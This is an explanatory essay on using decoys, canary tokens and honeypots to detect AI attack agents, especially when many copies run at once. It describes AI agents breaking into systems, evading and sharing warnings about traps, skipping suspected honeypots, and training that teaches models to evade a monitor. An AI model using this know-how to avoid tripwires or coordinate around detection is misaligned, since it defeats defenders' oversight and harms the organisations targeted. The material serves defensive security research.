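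An earlier Tracebit benchmark, from June, comes closer to that. It covered 951 attack runs by ten models, before the company had developed the wider set of traps. Tracebit reports that 95.9% of the agents that gained administrator control had touched a canary before their first critical action, and that the median first touch came in under two minutes. About one in 24 of these agents therefore gave no warning before doing something critical. The alert came a median of eight minutes before the first critical action, according to Tracebit's page for a webinar on the benchmark. That page also gives the 95.9% as though it applied to all 951 runs, but it probably applies only to the agents that gained administrator control, which are the attackers a defender most needs to catch.

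Touching a canary did not stop the agents in Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026), an October study of 773 attack runs by seven models. Agents reached an objective in 70 of the 71 comparison runs, which had ordinary canaries but none of the study's nine extra traps. With all nine added, they did so in 13 of 70 runs. Nobody responded to alerts in the test, so the improvement came from the traps that delayed or misled the agents.

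### When several agents share a target

The ARTEX figure is a rate per run, and each run involved a team of agents. A run counts as a hit if any one of them touches a canary. The chance that a particular agent touches one could therefore be much lower than 100%, and the published result isn't enough to calculate it.

Ghifiardi did count agents individually. In three small trials, five attacking agents and one legitimate agent, all driven by language models, used the same mock records service at the same time. Four of the five attackers used the planted key and lost their access in the first trial, none did in the second, and three did in the third. That makes seven out of 15, well below the 19 out of 20 in Ghifiardi's tests of one agent at a time.

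The agents were small models that often failed for reasons unrelated to the defence, so these results don't show that agents in groups are twice as good at avoiding decoys. In the second trial, all six agents shared one copy of the model software and ran out of time after about five turns each in three minutes. In the third, the attackers kept trying to export records from an address that didn't exist.

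The third trial does show that some agents learn little from a block. The three attackers that used the planted key lost access 39 to 59 seconds after the service showed it to them. They then made 58 more requests, all refused, including some that used the same fake key minutes later. A more capable agent would probably have worked out what had happened.

Even runs that are supposed to be separate can affect one another. While building its test environment, Tracebit discovered that agents were finding footholds left by agents from earlier runs. An agent that starts from one of these footholds needs to search less, so it has fewer chances to touch a decoy. Tracebit now gives each run a blank environment and can operate 120 of them at once.

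### A perfect protection rate and eight agents in the wild

Ayzenshteyn, Weiss and Mirsky (2025) of Ben-Gurion University report in *Cloak, Honey, Trap* that they protected all 11 of their test machines, which were built for hacking competitions, from AI agents. Their defenses didn't assume any inside knowledge of the attacking model.

This 100% is a protection rate. The researchers had 15 techniques, grouped into six strategies, and honeytokens designed for language models were only part of that set. Others hid valuable files behind misleading information or trapped the agent in an endless loop. If a loop stops an agent before it finds a honeytoken, the machine is protected but no alarm goes off.

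Ghifiardi's experiment shows why the two rates need to be kept separate. The agent exported the records in all 20 sessions when a real key was exposed, and in none when the key was removed or replaced with a planted one. The decoy added an alarm but prevented no more exports than removing the key did.

There is much less evidence from outside the laboratory. *LLM Agent Honeypot* (Reworr, 2024) describes a honeypot that Palisade Research, which studies risks from AI, put on the public internet for about three months. It was a deliberately vulnerable server with hidden text addressed to language models. An AI agent might follow this text and reveal itself, while an ordinary attack script would ignore it. The system also used response times to tell agents from other attackers.

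The honeypot recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and identified eight potential AI agents, about one per million attempts. This gives some idea of how rare such agents were in 2024, but not of what share the honeypot catches, because nobody knows how many passed it by or visited it without being recognised. The figure is also far out of date, given that criminals now have tools like ARTEX. The detection method may be getting weaker as well. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), a study of how to identify the model behind an attack, notes that developers increasingly train models to resist instructions hidden in the material they read. It also mentions attack agents that skip machines they suspect of being honeypots.

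### Placement and task

Depending on where a decoy is placed, the rate at which an agent sets it off can range from nearly zero to nearly one. In Ghifiardi's first experiment, the decoys were a backup file with a fake key and an old internal interface mentioned in the documentation. The agent didn't need either to reach the records. It found a real key on another page and exported the records in six requests without touching the decoys. In the later experiment, the fake key replaced the real one, and the agent nearly always used it.

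The model and the task also changed, so the comparison is not clean. The first result is also weak evidence because it comes from only two sessions. Both began from the same random seed, the number that fixes a model's random choices, and both took six requests and exactly 8,030 tokens, so they look like one observation made twice. The same problem could arise on a larger scale if a defender tested a decoy on a thousand near-identical copies and treated them as a thousand separate tests.

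How often an agent sets off a decoy also depends on what kind of contact triggers the alarm. Anthropic's hook reacts when an agent reads a token, while Ghifiardi's service reacts only when an agent uses one. An alarm on reading would have caught all 20 of Ghifiardi's sessions, but it would also have fired on the honest agent that saw the bait and left it alone. *AgentLSD* (2026), a test that plants misleading material in security exercises, logs how agents interact with its traps, including whether an agent came across one at all.

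How much an agent searches depends on its task. The attacking agents in Tracebit's tests had a few permissions and an unfamiliar account with around 300 resources, so they had to look around, and decoys work well when agents have to do that. Ghifiardi's first agent already had a working route to the records, so it had no reason to explore. Many of the OpenAI agents had impossible tasks and large budgets, so they probably behaved more like Tracebit's agents than like an agent that finishes a routine job in a few minutes.

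### Model and suspicion

The models in the ARTEX runs differed by a factor of eight in how soon they touched a canary, and GPT-6 Astra was by far the slowest. In the October study, which did not use ARTEX, Astra's runs lasted nine minutes on average when the account held only ordinary canaries. An alarm after twelve and a half minutes would have come too late for a run of that length. The two set-ups differ, and the extra traps may have caused some of the delay, so the comparison only suggests a possible problem. However, Tracebit says it finds more capable models harder to deceive.

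The software around the model also matters. With all nine traps in place, Astra reached an objective in eight of ten runs in October and in none of ten runs with ARTEX in November. A hit rate measured for a model in one set-up may not hold for the same model in another.

An agent's suspicions can change the outcome more than any of this. In the June benchmark, telling agents that there might be deception cut the rate of full compromise from 20% to 3%. In October, Tracebit planted a fake security report that described real targets as decoys, and runs reaching an objective fell from 39 out of 40 to 2 out of 40 for the four models it compared. Some agents believed the report and gave up early. Suspicion of decoys protected real targets here, but an agent that avoids a real target because it looks like a trap will presumably also avoid real traps, without setting off an alarm.

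Tests can accidentally make agents suspicious. Some agents noticed that Tracebit's early imitation of AWS was fake. *Honeyval* (2026), which evaluated honeypots that use a language model to imitate a web service, normally let the attacking agents report that they had detected a honeypot and leave. Offering that option effectively told them that they might be in a honeypot. Hit rates from such tests may be too low for intruders who don't expect decoys, and about right for those who have learned to be wary.

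However, agents sometimes keep acting on traps they say they have recognised, according to work by Prinos and colleagues cited in *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (2026).

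## How the number of copies changes the chance that a trap fires

Tests on one agent at a time give the hit rate of a single copy. Suppose that each of n copies has the same hit rate p, and that what one copy does has no bearing on the others. One copy then stays clear of the trap with probability 1 − p, and all n stay clear with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one of them trips the wire is

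1 − (1 − p)^n

If each copy independently has a 1% chance of setting off a trap, the chance that at least one of 500 copies sets it off is 99.3%.

A defender can also turn the formula round and ask how good a trap has to be. For a desired chance P of at least one alarm, the hit rate needed per copy is

p = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n)

With 1,000 copies, a trap has a 99% chance of firing if the hit rate is just 0.46%, or about one copy in 217. With 10,000 copies, the number OpenAI ran on its fluid problem, the hit rate only has to be 0.046%. As a rule of thumb, the average number of copies that trip the wire (the number of copies, n, times the hit rate, p) has to be about 4.6 for a 99% chance and about 3 for a 95% chance.

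The formula gives the chance of noticing the group, but finding all its members is much harder. If each of 500 copies has a 1% chance of tripping the wire, the wire will catch about five and miss about 495.

Differences between the copies also don't matter much. If 250 of the 500 have a hit rate of 2% and the other 250 never go near the trap, the chance of an alarm is 99.4%, practically the same as before. It matters more that adding copies adds exposure to the trap and that the copies act independently, and either assumption can fail.

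### Traps on unused internet addresses

Network defenders have used this formula for more than twenty years. A network telescope is a block of internet addresses that hardly anyone has a legitimate reason to contact, with equipment that records whatever arrives, so it works like a very large set of silent decoys. When a program looks for vulnerable machines by trying addresses at random, the share of its attempts that land in the telescope equals the telescope's coverage, meaning its share of all addresses.

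Moore, Shannon and colleagues (2004), in *Network Telescopes*, worked out how long detection takes. A machine that tries r addresses per second makes rT attempts in T seconds, so the chance that the telescope records at least one is 1 − (1 − p)^(rT), where p is now the coverage. Solving for time gives

T = ln(1 − P) / (r × ln(1 − p))

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the time needed for a 95% chance of detection when each machine tries ten addresses per second. The times for one machine come from Moore and colleagues. Those for a hundred machines are a hundred times shorter, because only the total number of attempts matters.

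| Addresses in the telescope | Share of all addresses | One machine | A hundred machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.8 million | 1 in 256 | 1.3 minutes | 0.8 seconds |
| 65,536 | 1 in 65,536 | 5.5 hours | 3.3 minutes |
| 256 | 1 in 16.8 million | 58 days | 14 hours |

The gain matters most in practice for the smallest telescope. Few scans last 58 days, so a defender with 256 addresses would probably miss a lone machine but would have a good chance of detecting a group of a hundred within a day.

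Short jobs are hard to catch even with good coverage. A machine that tries only ten addresses has less than a 4% chance of touching the largest telescope in the table. If a hundred machines each try ten, the chance that at least one touches it is 98%.

Detecting a group is also easier than finding its members. The internet worm Code-Red tried fewer than ten addresses per second from each infected machine. At that rate, a network telescope of 65,536 addresses would record less than 43% of the infected machines in an hour. But 360,000 infected machines, the number in a simulation by Moore and colleagues, would together touch it about 55 times per second.

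These times are calculations, and real traffic matches them only in part. Degen, Kempen and colleagues, in *Through a Smaller Lens*, examined a week of traffic from April 2025 at three telescopes in different parts of the address space. They compared a block of 65,536 addresses at each telescope and found that 37% of recorded sources reached all three blocks within an hour. They calculate that a machine choosing addresses at random would need about 74 attempts per second to have a 95% chance of doing this, so a good deal of scanning is fast and indiscriminate.

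However, larger telescopes gave diminishing returns. In two of the three, a block of 65,536 addresses recorded only about 11 times as many sources per hour as a block of 256, though it was 256 times as large. Part of the reason is presumably that the busiest sources reach even a small block, so extra addresses mostly record machines the defender has already seen. Decoys probably also give diminishing returns, with the first few well-placed ones producing most of the detections.

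### Dividing a job and repeating it

A hundred copies are a hundred times easier to catch than one only if they make a hundred times as many attempts. They may instead split a fixed amount of work, in which case they are no easier to catch than a single copy doing all of it.

Suppose one place in 1,000 carries an alarm, and a job involves looking in 2,000 places chosen at random. A single agent doing the whole job trips an alarm with probability 1 − 0.999^2000, or about 86%. If a hundred copies divide the job equally, each looks in 20 places and has about a 2% chance of tripping an alarm. The chance that at least one copy trips an alarm is still about 86%, because together they look in the same number of places.

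If each of the hundred copies does the whole job and chooses its places independently, they make 200,000 contacts and an alarm is practically certain. If they all work through the same list of 2,000 places, either all of them hit a trap or none do, and the chance of an alarm falls back to 86%.

Most real divisions of labour fall between these cases, because every new copy has to orient itself before starting on its share. If each of the hundred copies looks in 20 places to do this, the group makes 4,000 contacts instead of 2,000, and the chance that a trap fires rises to 98%. A defender facing a well-organised group may therefore do better to put decoys where every copy looks when it starts up than deep inside the material the copies divide among themselves.

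A scan of the internet in February 2011 shows how finely a task can be divided. *Analysis of a "/0" Stealth Scan from a Botnet*, by Dainotti, King and colleagues, describes the scan as recorded by a network telescope covering one internet address in 256. The botnet, a network of hijacked computers under common control, used about 3 million source addresses over 12 days. The telescope received only about 20 million probes, or roughly seven from each source. If every source had tried all 14.5 million telescope addresses that the scan reached, the telescope would have received about 43 trillion.

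Addresses that the scan reached had an average of 1.39 visitors each, and about 13% of the telescope's addresses had none. A defender with a single decoy address there would have had roughly a one in eight chance of recording nothing from 3 million sources. If the sources had chosen addresses at random, the same number of probes would have missed about 30% of the addresses, making the decoy even less likely to record a visit. The telescope as a whole was certain to detect the scan because the scan covered so many addresses, and a single source with enough time to do the same work would have touched it about as often.

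In earlier botnets, by contrast, groups of 200 to 3,700 machines scanned the same ranges independently and with a lot of overlap, according to the studies that Dainotti and colleagues review. For those groups, more machines meant more exposure.

A parent AI agent and its subagents divide a task, while isolated evaluation runs come closer to repeating it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face began as separate runs and then pooled what they found, which presumably saved some of them from searching where others had already looked. A defender therefore can't tell much about the copies' exposure to traps from their number without knowing how they split the work.

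### When the agent chooses where to look

A random scanner touches decoys in proportion to their number. This holds only if the scanner has no bias towards or away from the telescope's addresses, which is the condition Moore and colleagues stress most. They note that a bias makes a telescope behave like one of a different size.

AI agents are designed to search selectively. An agent reads file names, documentation and its own instructions, and goes where it expects to find something useful. Suppose a company account has 300 resources, and three of them are decoys. An agent that opens two resources at random has about a 2% chance of touching a decoy. If the decoys are among ten resources that appear to hold passwords, and an agent looking for a password opens two of those ten, its chance is 53%. If it needs no password, the chance may be zero. Coverage is 1% in all three cases, so the useful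 figure for agents is how likely they are to visit the places that have an alarm, which a defender can learn only by testing.

A random scanner picks each address independently of the last, while an agent follows up what it finds and stops once it has what it was looking for. Running an agent twice as long may therefore give it much less than twice the exposure to traps. An agent can also read a decoy and react to it, whereas a scanner that reaches a silent address gets no answer and keeps scanning.

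Even on the internet, many scanners choose their targets. Degen and colleagues cite an analysis of firewall logs from a company that delivers web content, which found that 30% of scans were confined to particular parts of the internet. Richter and Berger note in *Scanning the Scanners* that telescope studies have concentrated on random scans, and they instead collected unwanted traffic at the firewalls of some 89,000 working machines. IPv6, the newer address system, has far too many addresses to try them all, so scanners pick targets from public data. Such scanners are a closer parallel to an agent in a large company network than random scanners are.

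The largest telescope that Degen and colleagues studied recorded at least 19.9% fewer sources per address than blocks of the same size in the other two telescopes. They suggest that some sources don't target it. If the reason is a rule in a scanning program, every machine that runs the program will skip the telescope, so adding machines won't make the telescope more likely to detect it.

### When every copy avoids the same trap

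In the earlier example of 500 copies with an average hit rate of 1%, the chance of an alarm was 99.4% when half the copies had a hit rate of 2% and the rest never met the trap. Now suppose the hit rate varies between settings instead of between copies. In half the settings every copy has a hit rate of 2%, and in the other half no copy ever meets the trap, perhaps because it sits in a folder that this model never opens. The average hit rate is still 1%, but the chance of an alarm in a randomly chosen setting is 50%, and even a million copies would not raise it above that.

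In general, if there is a probability c that all the copies avoid the trap, the chance of an alarm is

(1 − c) × (1 − (1 − p)^n)

where p is the hit rate in the remaining cases. However many copies run, this can never exceed 1 − c. With c at 10% and p at 1%, 500 copies give 89%, and no number gives more than 90%.

The 93% hit rate of Anthropic's honeytokens could come from misses scattered at random or from misses confined to a few badly covered sandboxes. If the misses are random, two copies escaping from the same sandbox would trigger at least one block about 99.5% of the time. Adding copies would leave the rate at 93% if the misses are confined to those few sandboxes.

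Real behaviour is rarely as clear-cut as "always" and "never", so statisticians often use a smoother model, the beta-binomial. In this model, each setting has its own hit rate, shared by every copy in that setting. The rates are drawn from a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. With parameters 0.1 and 0.9, the average rate is 10%, but the rate is below 1% in about 62% of settings and above 50% in about 8%.

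The probability that all copies stay clear is easy to build up one copy at a time:

0.9/1 × 1.9/2 × 2.9/3 × … (n factors)

The first copy has a 10% chance of triggering the trap. If it doesn't, the setting is more likely to be one where copies rarely trigger it, so the chance falls to 5% for the second copy, to about 3% for the third if the second also avoids the trap, and so on. After 100 copies have avoided the trap, the chance that the next one triggers it is about 0.1%.

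| Copies | All stay clear if independent | All stay clear in the beta-binomial model | Independent copies with the same chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 1 |
| 10 | 35% | 74% | 2.9 |
| 100 | 0.003% | 59% | 5.0 |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 47% | 7.2 |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 37% | 9.4 |

So a hundred of these correlated copies are about as likely to set off an alarm as five independent ones. In this model, the chance of an alarm keeps rising toward 100% as copies are added, but extremely slowly. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) derives the general rule that, for large n, the chance of no success in n tries shrinks in proportion to n^(−α), where α is the first parameter. With α at 0.1, halving the chance of no alarm takes about a thousand times as many copies. Reaching a 99% chance of an alarm would take 44 independent copies or about 5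 × 10^19 correlated ones.

The parameters here are illustrative, but there is some support for using a beta-binomial model. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) fits one to counts of how often language models solve problems in repeated attempts, and gets better predictions than an earlier method. Problems differ in difficulty much as settings might differ in how visible a decoy is.

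### How copies come to behave alike without messages

A model's weights turn the text in its context into a probability for each possible next step. Two copies with the same weights, instructions and list of files therefore have the same probability of opening a particular file. Their actions can differ only because each copy picks its step by an independent random draw. If the shared probability is close to zero, nearly all the copies will leave the file unopened, even without communicating.

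Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, measured both parts of this. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to questions that call for a rough estimate of some quantity. On any one question, the errors of copies in the same run were almost uncorrelated, as independent draws should be. Across questions, though, the error that all copies of a model shared accounted for about 91% of the variation. They convert this into an effective number of copies with a standard formula,

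n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where ρ is the correlation between two copies. With ρ at 0.906, thirty copies are worth 1.1. Averaging the answers of thirty copies reduced the error of a single copy by a median of only 1.7%.

That formula concerns averages, whereas a tripwire fails to fire only if every copy misses it. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (Beaumaster and Schrater, 2026) comes closer to this case by measuring how often all the copies go wrong at once. The models it tested read the opening of a game of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, and had to infer which of two hint conventions each player was using. When there was evidence to go on, Claude Opus 5.5 misread a player 11% of the time. If their errors were independent, three copies working separately would all misread the same player 0.15% of the time. But they did so 9% of the time, which makes three copies equivalent to 1.11 independent ones.

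The weaker GPT-5.4-mini was wrong 32% of the time, but three of its copies were worth 1.64 independent ones. The stronger model avoided many scattered mistakes but still made those that all its copies share. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern across different models. Their errors overlap more when the models are accurate, come from the same developer or share a base architecture. If this carries over to decoys, extra copies will add less to detection as models improve.

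When the Hanabi models had no evidence about a player, most of their answers were "A", the convention listed first in the instructions. Agents may well share similar defaults about where to look for a password, so a decoy placed anywhere else could fail to catch any of them.

Beaumaster and Schrater also prove that when copies share a rate that varies from case to case, the chance that all of them fail is never lower than the independent formula gives for the same average. A defender who puts an average hit rate into 1 − (1 − p)^n therefore gets the highest chance of the trap firing that such copies allow. The chance can be higher only if the copies actively spread out, as the sources in the 2011 scan did.

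None of these experiments involved traps. An estimate or a judgement about a card player is a single answer, while an agent takes hundreds of steps, and small random differences early on can lead two copies to act quite differently later. Agents could therefore be less correlated than the answers in these experiments, particularly on long and open-ended tasks. On short tasks with a single obvious route, copies may be just as correlated as those answers.

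### Adding variety

The simplest way to make copies differ is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes a model's random choices more varied. Fortuna and Bertalanič raised it from 0.4 to 1.0 in four models. The spread of answers more than quadrupled, but the error of a team of ten changed by about 1% at most. Temperature may matter more for tripwires, because a single odd copy can set off an alarm even if its answer would hardly move an average. If a higher temperature raised each copy's chance of triggering the trap from 0.01% to 0.5%, the chance of an alarm from 1,000 copies would rise from about 10% to 99%. A higher temperature can't help if no plausible route leads to the decoy.

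More thinking didn't make the copies more independent either. At its highest reasoning setting, Opus 5.5 used 13 times as many tokens on each Hanabi answer, but three copies were still equivalent to only 1.10 independent ones. Beaumaster and Schrater also swapped the definitions under the two conventions' labels, and three copies were still equivalent to between 1.08 and 1.51 independent ones.

Mixing models helps somewhat more than using copies of the same one. In teams of three drawn from four Claude models, all three members misread a player 7.5% of the time, compared with 9% for three copies of Opus, even though the members of the mixed teams were less accurate individually. In the estimation experiment, thirty answers from different models would be worth 1.65 independent ones, compared with 1.1 for thirty from the same model. Both improvements are small compared with what the independent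 formula predicts.

Varying the tasks should raise the chance that a trap fires the most, because it changes the situation that the copies share. In the beta-binomial example, a hundred copies in one setting all avoid the trap 59% of the time. Ten copies in one setting all avoid it 74% of the time, so if the hundred copies are split evenly across ten unrelated settings, the chance that all of them avoid it is 0.74^10, or about 5%. With a hundred unrelated settings, the chance drops to 0.003%, the same as for independent copies. The OpenAI tests give some reason to expect that tasks have a large effect, since the agents that used the message board had mostly received impossible ones. But a habit that the model shows in every task would keep the settings from being fully unrelated.

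Defenders can vary their traps more easily than the copies' tasks, because they usually don't choose what an intruder's agents work on and can't reorganise a company's work to suit its alarms. If there is a 10% chance that all the copies avoid a planted password, and an independent 10% chance that they all avoid a decoy server, there is a 1% chance that they all avoid both. A second password of the same kind in a similar folder would help much less than the decoy server. Varying the traps also doesn't protect against reasons for avoidance that apply to every trap, such as a general suspicion of anything that looks too easy.

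The same arithmetic applies to testing. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) describes an experiment in which language-model agents each extracted an estimate from a document, and a program combined their reports as if they were independent. The range it produced contained the true value 94% of the time with one report, but only 26% of the time with 32 reports on the same document. The errors of repeated readings had a correlation of about 0.72, so treating them as independent made the range far too narrow. The problem disappeared when the reports drew on 16 separate documents.

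In a decoy test, adding copies in one setting also provides almost no information about c, the share of settings where every copy gets past. Estimating c requires testing many settings. Even if Anthropic's tokens had caught at least one escape in each of its 26 sandboxes, and the sandboxes were a random sample of the places where agents work, c could still be as high as 11% at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 1% would take about 300 settings.

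## When copies tell one another about the traps

Copies can behave alike towards a trap without communicating, but if they can exchange messages, one that runs into a decoy can also warn the others to stay away from it. Older automated attacks couldn't do this. As Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026) point out in a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, botnets and worms run the same playbook on every machine they infect, so one shared signature can stop them all. Agents, by contrast, can change their plans partway through an attack.

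A warning about a trap reduces the number of later alarms, but it can't prevent the first one, because no copy has anything to report until one has touched a decoy. Other messages can prevent the first alarm. For example, a copy that is told where the real passwords are has less reason to search, so it may never come across a decoy. Warnings don't hurt a defender who stops the whole group at the first alarm, but they may do serious harm to one who waits for a second alarm or wants to know which copies belong to the group.

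### The race between the warning and the response

When a copy realises it has touched a decoy, its warning helps the other copies only if it reaches them before the defender stops them. A warning that takes two minutes makes no difference if the defender halts every copy within one. If the warning takes one minute and the defender takes 30, the other copies keep running for 29 minutes after learning about the trap.

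Warnings can travel fast. On the OpenAI agents' second message board, a new message appeared about every nine seconds during the first three hours. But an agent doesn't read messages while it waits for a long command to finish, so some copies will get a warning much later than others.

Even a quick response fails to stop the other copies if it blocks only the one that touched the decoy. The service in Ghifiardi's group trials blocked that copy for 15 minutes at a time. In a trial that used scripted programs instead of language models, four attackers lost access this way, while the legitimate program exported its records normally before and after. But any attacker that had been told about the decoy key and avoided it would also have kept its access.

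Traps that waste an agent's time give defenders a better chance to respond. In Tracebit's October study, agents reached an objective within five minutes in 41 of the 71 comparison runs, but in none of the 70 runs with all nine extra traps. One of these traps uses staged encryption to draw an agent into slow decryption work. With that trap alone, GLM took an average of 31 minutes to reach its first objective instead of four, although it succeeded in all ten runs. These runs were separate, however. In a group that communicates, one copy could lose half an hour on the encryption and save the others that time by telling them what it found.

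### Twenty decoys among two hundred files

Suppose that a folder holds 200 files, 20 of them decoys, and each copy opens ten files at random. The chance that a copy opens no decoy is

180/200 × 179/199 × … × 171/191 ≈ 34%

so the hit rate is 66%. Suppose also that a copy recognises a decoy once it has opened it, and that the copies work one after another, each starting with everything the earlier ones learned. Nobody responds to the alarms, so the warning always wins the race.

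The copies gain more from sharing what they find when the decoys resemble one another. Opening one of 20 unrelated decoys exposes only that one, but if they look alike, perhaps because one tool made them all from the same template, opening one exposes all 20.

| Decoys | Do copies share? | Average alerts from 10 copies | Average alerts from 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | No | 10 | 100 |
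| Alike | No | 7 | 66 |
| Unrelated | Yes | 8 | 20 |
| Alike | Yes | 1 | 1 |

The chance of at least one alert is nearly 100% in every row, but the number of alerts varies greatly. Copies expose unrelated decoys one at a time, and it takes about 14 copies to expose half of them. When the decoys are similar, a hundred copies that share what they learn set off only one alert. That alert identifies only one copy, and a busy analyst might dismiss it as a mistake.

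Similar decoys work better when the copies run at the same time, because a warning takes time to spread. If each of 100 copies opens one file a minute, about ten will touch a decoy in the first minute. If a warning takes three minutes to reach everyone, it will arrive after about 27 alerts. Large groups working in parallel therefore trigger more alerts than the table suggests, unless they send a few copies ahead while the rest wait.

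### Making a warning less useful

The simplest remedy is to use different kinds of decoys. Tracebit recommends this, arguing that variety creates doubt and improves the chance of detection. It takes more work, however, because somebody has to make each kind look plausible in its surroundings, whereas a template can produce 20 similar decoys as easily as one.

A defender can also give each copy its own decoys. A warning about a particular file is then useless to the other copies, which don't have that file, and in the example the number of alerts from 100 copies goes back up to 100. This suits isolated test runs, where each instance already has its own environment, but is much harder when the copies share a server or a cloud account. The defender also has to record which decoy belongs to which copy, and copies that exchange information may notice differences between environments that should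 be identical. If all the decoys follow one pattern, a warning about the pattern will still help other copies avoid them.

*AgentSnare* (2026) goes further by building the decoys while the agent is at work, on the grounds that fixed ones can't adapt to its changing strategy. The system keeps what an agent sees later in a session consistent with what it saw earlier. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* cites *AgentSnare*'s main result, that agents exploited no real target in three attempts at each of 15 tasks. Keeping decoys consistent is presumably easier for one agent than for a hundred that can compare what they have seen.

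Replacing decoys regularly makes old warnings out of date. It also removes old decoys that no longer fit their surroundings. Tracebit says an AI system can pick these out by going through large amounts of data, for example by finding a resource that nobody has opened for six months. Monthly replacement helps against notes that one run leaves for the next, but it does nothing against a group that finishes within hours. In the example, swapping all 20 similar decoys for a new design would produce only about one more alert each time. Frequent replacement also takes work, and a brand-new file in an old folder can look out of place.

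### Silent alarms and blocking alarms

A silent alarm alerts the defender without interrupting the copy, while a blocking alarm stops the copy and so reveals that something is there. Most commercial decoys are silent. Tracebit's *How do I detect an AI-driven or agentic cyberattack?* (2026) acknowledges that an ordinary canary raises an alert while the agent keeps moving. The company's first Context Bombs blocked the attacking model with text designed to trigger its safety training and make it refuse to continue. Anthropic's honeytoken filter also blocks, and a blocked subagent's parent can receive the error.

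It is hard to keep a trap secret after a copy triggers it. When an agent tries a fake key that opens nothing, the failure reveals the trap, whether or not the defender reacts. An alarm that fires when a copy only reads something is easier to keep secret.

In the earlier example of a hundred parallel copies, with similar decoys and a ten-minute response, a blocking alarm stops about ten copies in the first minute. If the warning has reached the other 90 by then, they finish their work without another alert, and blocking has prevented 90 of 1,000 file openings. A silent alarm prevents none, but if the copies don't recognise the decoys, the defender will have identified about 66 copies, instead of 10, after ten minutes.

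Blocking one copy at a time achieves little against a large group that shares warnings, unless a single step could do serious harm. For example, it makes sense to block a copy that is about to read a real password. When copies are only looking around, a silent alarm gives the defender time to find more of the group before acting against it. But waiting is risky, because a copy left running may do something worse than expected.

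A defender can also stop a copy from doing harm without revealing the trap. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* describes two older designs that redirect an intruder instead of blocking it. Shadow honeypots, from 2005, send suspicious traffic to a closely watched duplicate of the real service. Honey-patches, from 2014, wait for an intruder to try a weakness that the defender has already fixed, then move the intruder into a decoy that serves false information. A redirected copy may tell the others that its route works and bring them in after it. But the defender has to run a second system convincing enough to hold the copy's attention.

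Copies may also learn about the alarm through training. If a model earns less reward whenever a monitor stops it, training may teach it to avoid the monitor, and every later copy will inherit the habit without receiving any message. Anthropic faced this problem when it added a classifier, a program that flags concerning behaviour, to its reinforcement learning environments, in which a model practises tasks for reward. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company paused the higher-risk environments for several weeks and modified the classifier to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade it.

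### Professional hackers who expected decoys

The most careful experiment on how a warning affects intruders tested human attackers. In the two-day Tularosa study, professional red-teamers, who break into systems to test their security, attacked a simulated company network (Ferguson-Walter, Shade and colleagues, *The Tularosa Study*). *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analyses the results for 123 of the 139 participants. Most of the others were excluded because one session had data problems and another started late.

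Each participant spent a day on an identical network of 50 real machines. For about half the participants, the network also contained 50 decoys, which answered scans almost exactly as real machines did but resisted every attack. Some participants in each group had read a warning that the network might contain deception. All the participants worked alone, with dividers between the desks, and the organisers told them not to discuss the task.

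| Group | Participants | Successful exploits reported, per person | Alerts for one well-known attack on real machines, per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| No decoys, no warning | 35 | 8.4 | 3.9 |
| No decoys, warning | 28 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| Decoys, no warning | 30 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| Decoys, warning | 30 | 1.9 | 0.9 |

The decoys hindered participants, drawing 35% of the traffic they sent on those networks and 52% of the typed commands that named a machine's address. There was evidence that 13 people without decoys had taken valuable files, compared with six people with them, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The warning by itself had no statistically significant effect, although some people who received only the warning blamed their failures on decoys that did not exist.

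Among the participants who faced decoys, those who were warned set off an alert sooner, after 11.7 minutes on average compared with 20.6. They also set off more alerts, about 19,700 each compared with 12,100. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues think the vague warning made people look for the deception, and one participant admitted to wasting a lot of time on this. The researchers conclude that decoys may work better when attackers know about them.

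That conclusion depends on which alarm the defender uses. About nine in ten of the warned group's alerts recorded only a packet reaching a decoy, which any broad scan of the network will cause. But only 11 of the warned participants tried to log in to a decoy at least once, compared with 22 of the unwarned. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues attribute this to the warned group's slower progress and see no sign that its members were deliberately avoiding decoys. Whatever the reason, a defender who had alarms only on logins would have caught half as many warned participants as unwarned ones.

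In the strongest result for defenders, everyone who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes, writing that "every machine I came across seemed like it could be a honeypot." But the participants had one day for work that often takes a week or more, and they faced no penalty for getting caught. The analysis covers many measures, and several of the differences are barely statistically significant.

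A later paper, *Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021), reports that attackers who believed there was deception were more likely to express confusion and self-doubt, and to become frustrated. In a companion experiment, *The Moonraker Study*, Shade, Rogers and colleagues hid the deception inside the machines, so that certain commands returned false output. This kept participants from completing a data theft and left them more confused and surprised, but none of them had been warned about the deception.

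*A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025) simulates the unwarned Tularosa group, and 99.99% of its simulated attackers engage with a decoy. This result is weak support because the simulation starts from high belief and low scepticism, and because the Tularosa data it uses for comparison include no exact engagement rate.

### What carries over to AI agents

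The study shows how an intruder behaves after receiving a warning. A copy that starts work after another has reported a trap is in the same position. The study can't show how a warning spreads, because the participants could not talk to one another.

However, the warning in the study was vague, while a copy can pass on a trap's file name or exact description. In an earlier pilot, the organisers told participants to expect decoy systems, and this slowed their first actions. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues also expect decoys to work less well against people who know which product the defender uses and where the decoys are. The quicker first alert is therefore more likely to carry over to agents that only suspect there are traps than to agents that have a list of them.

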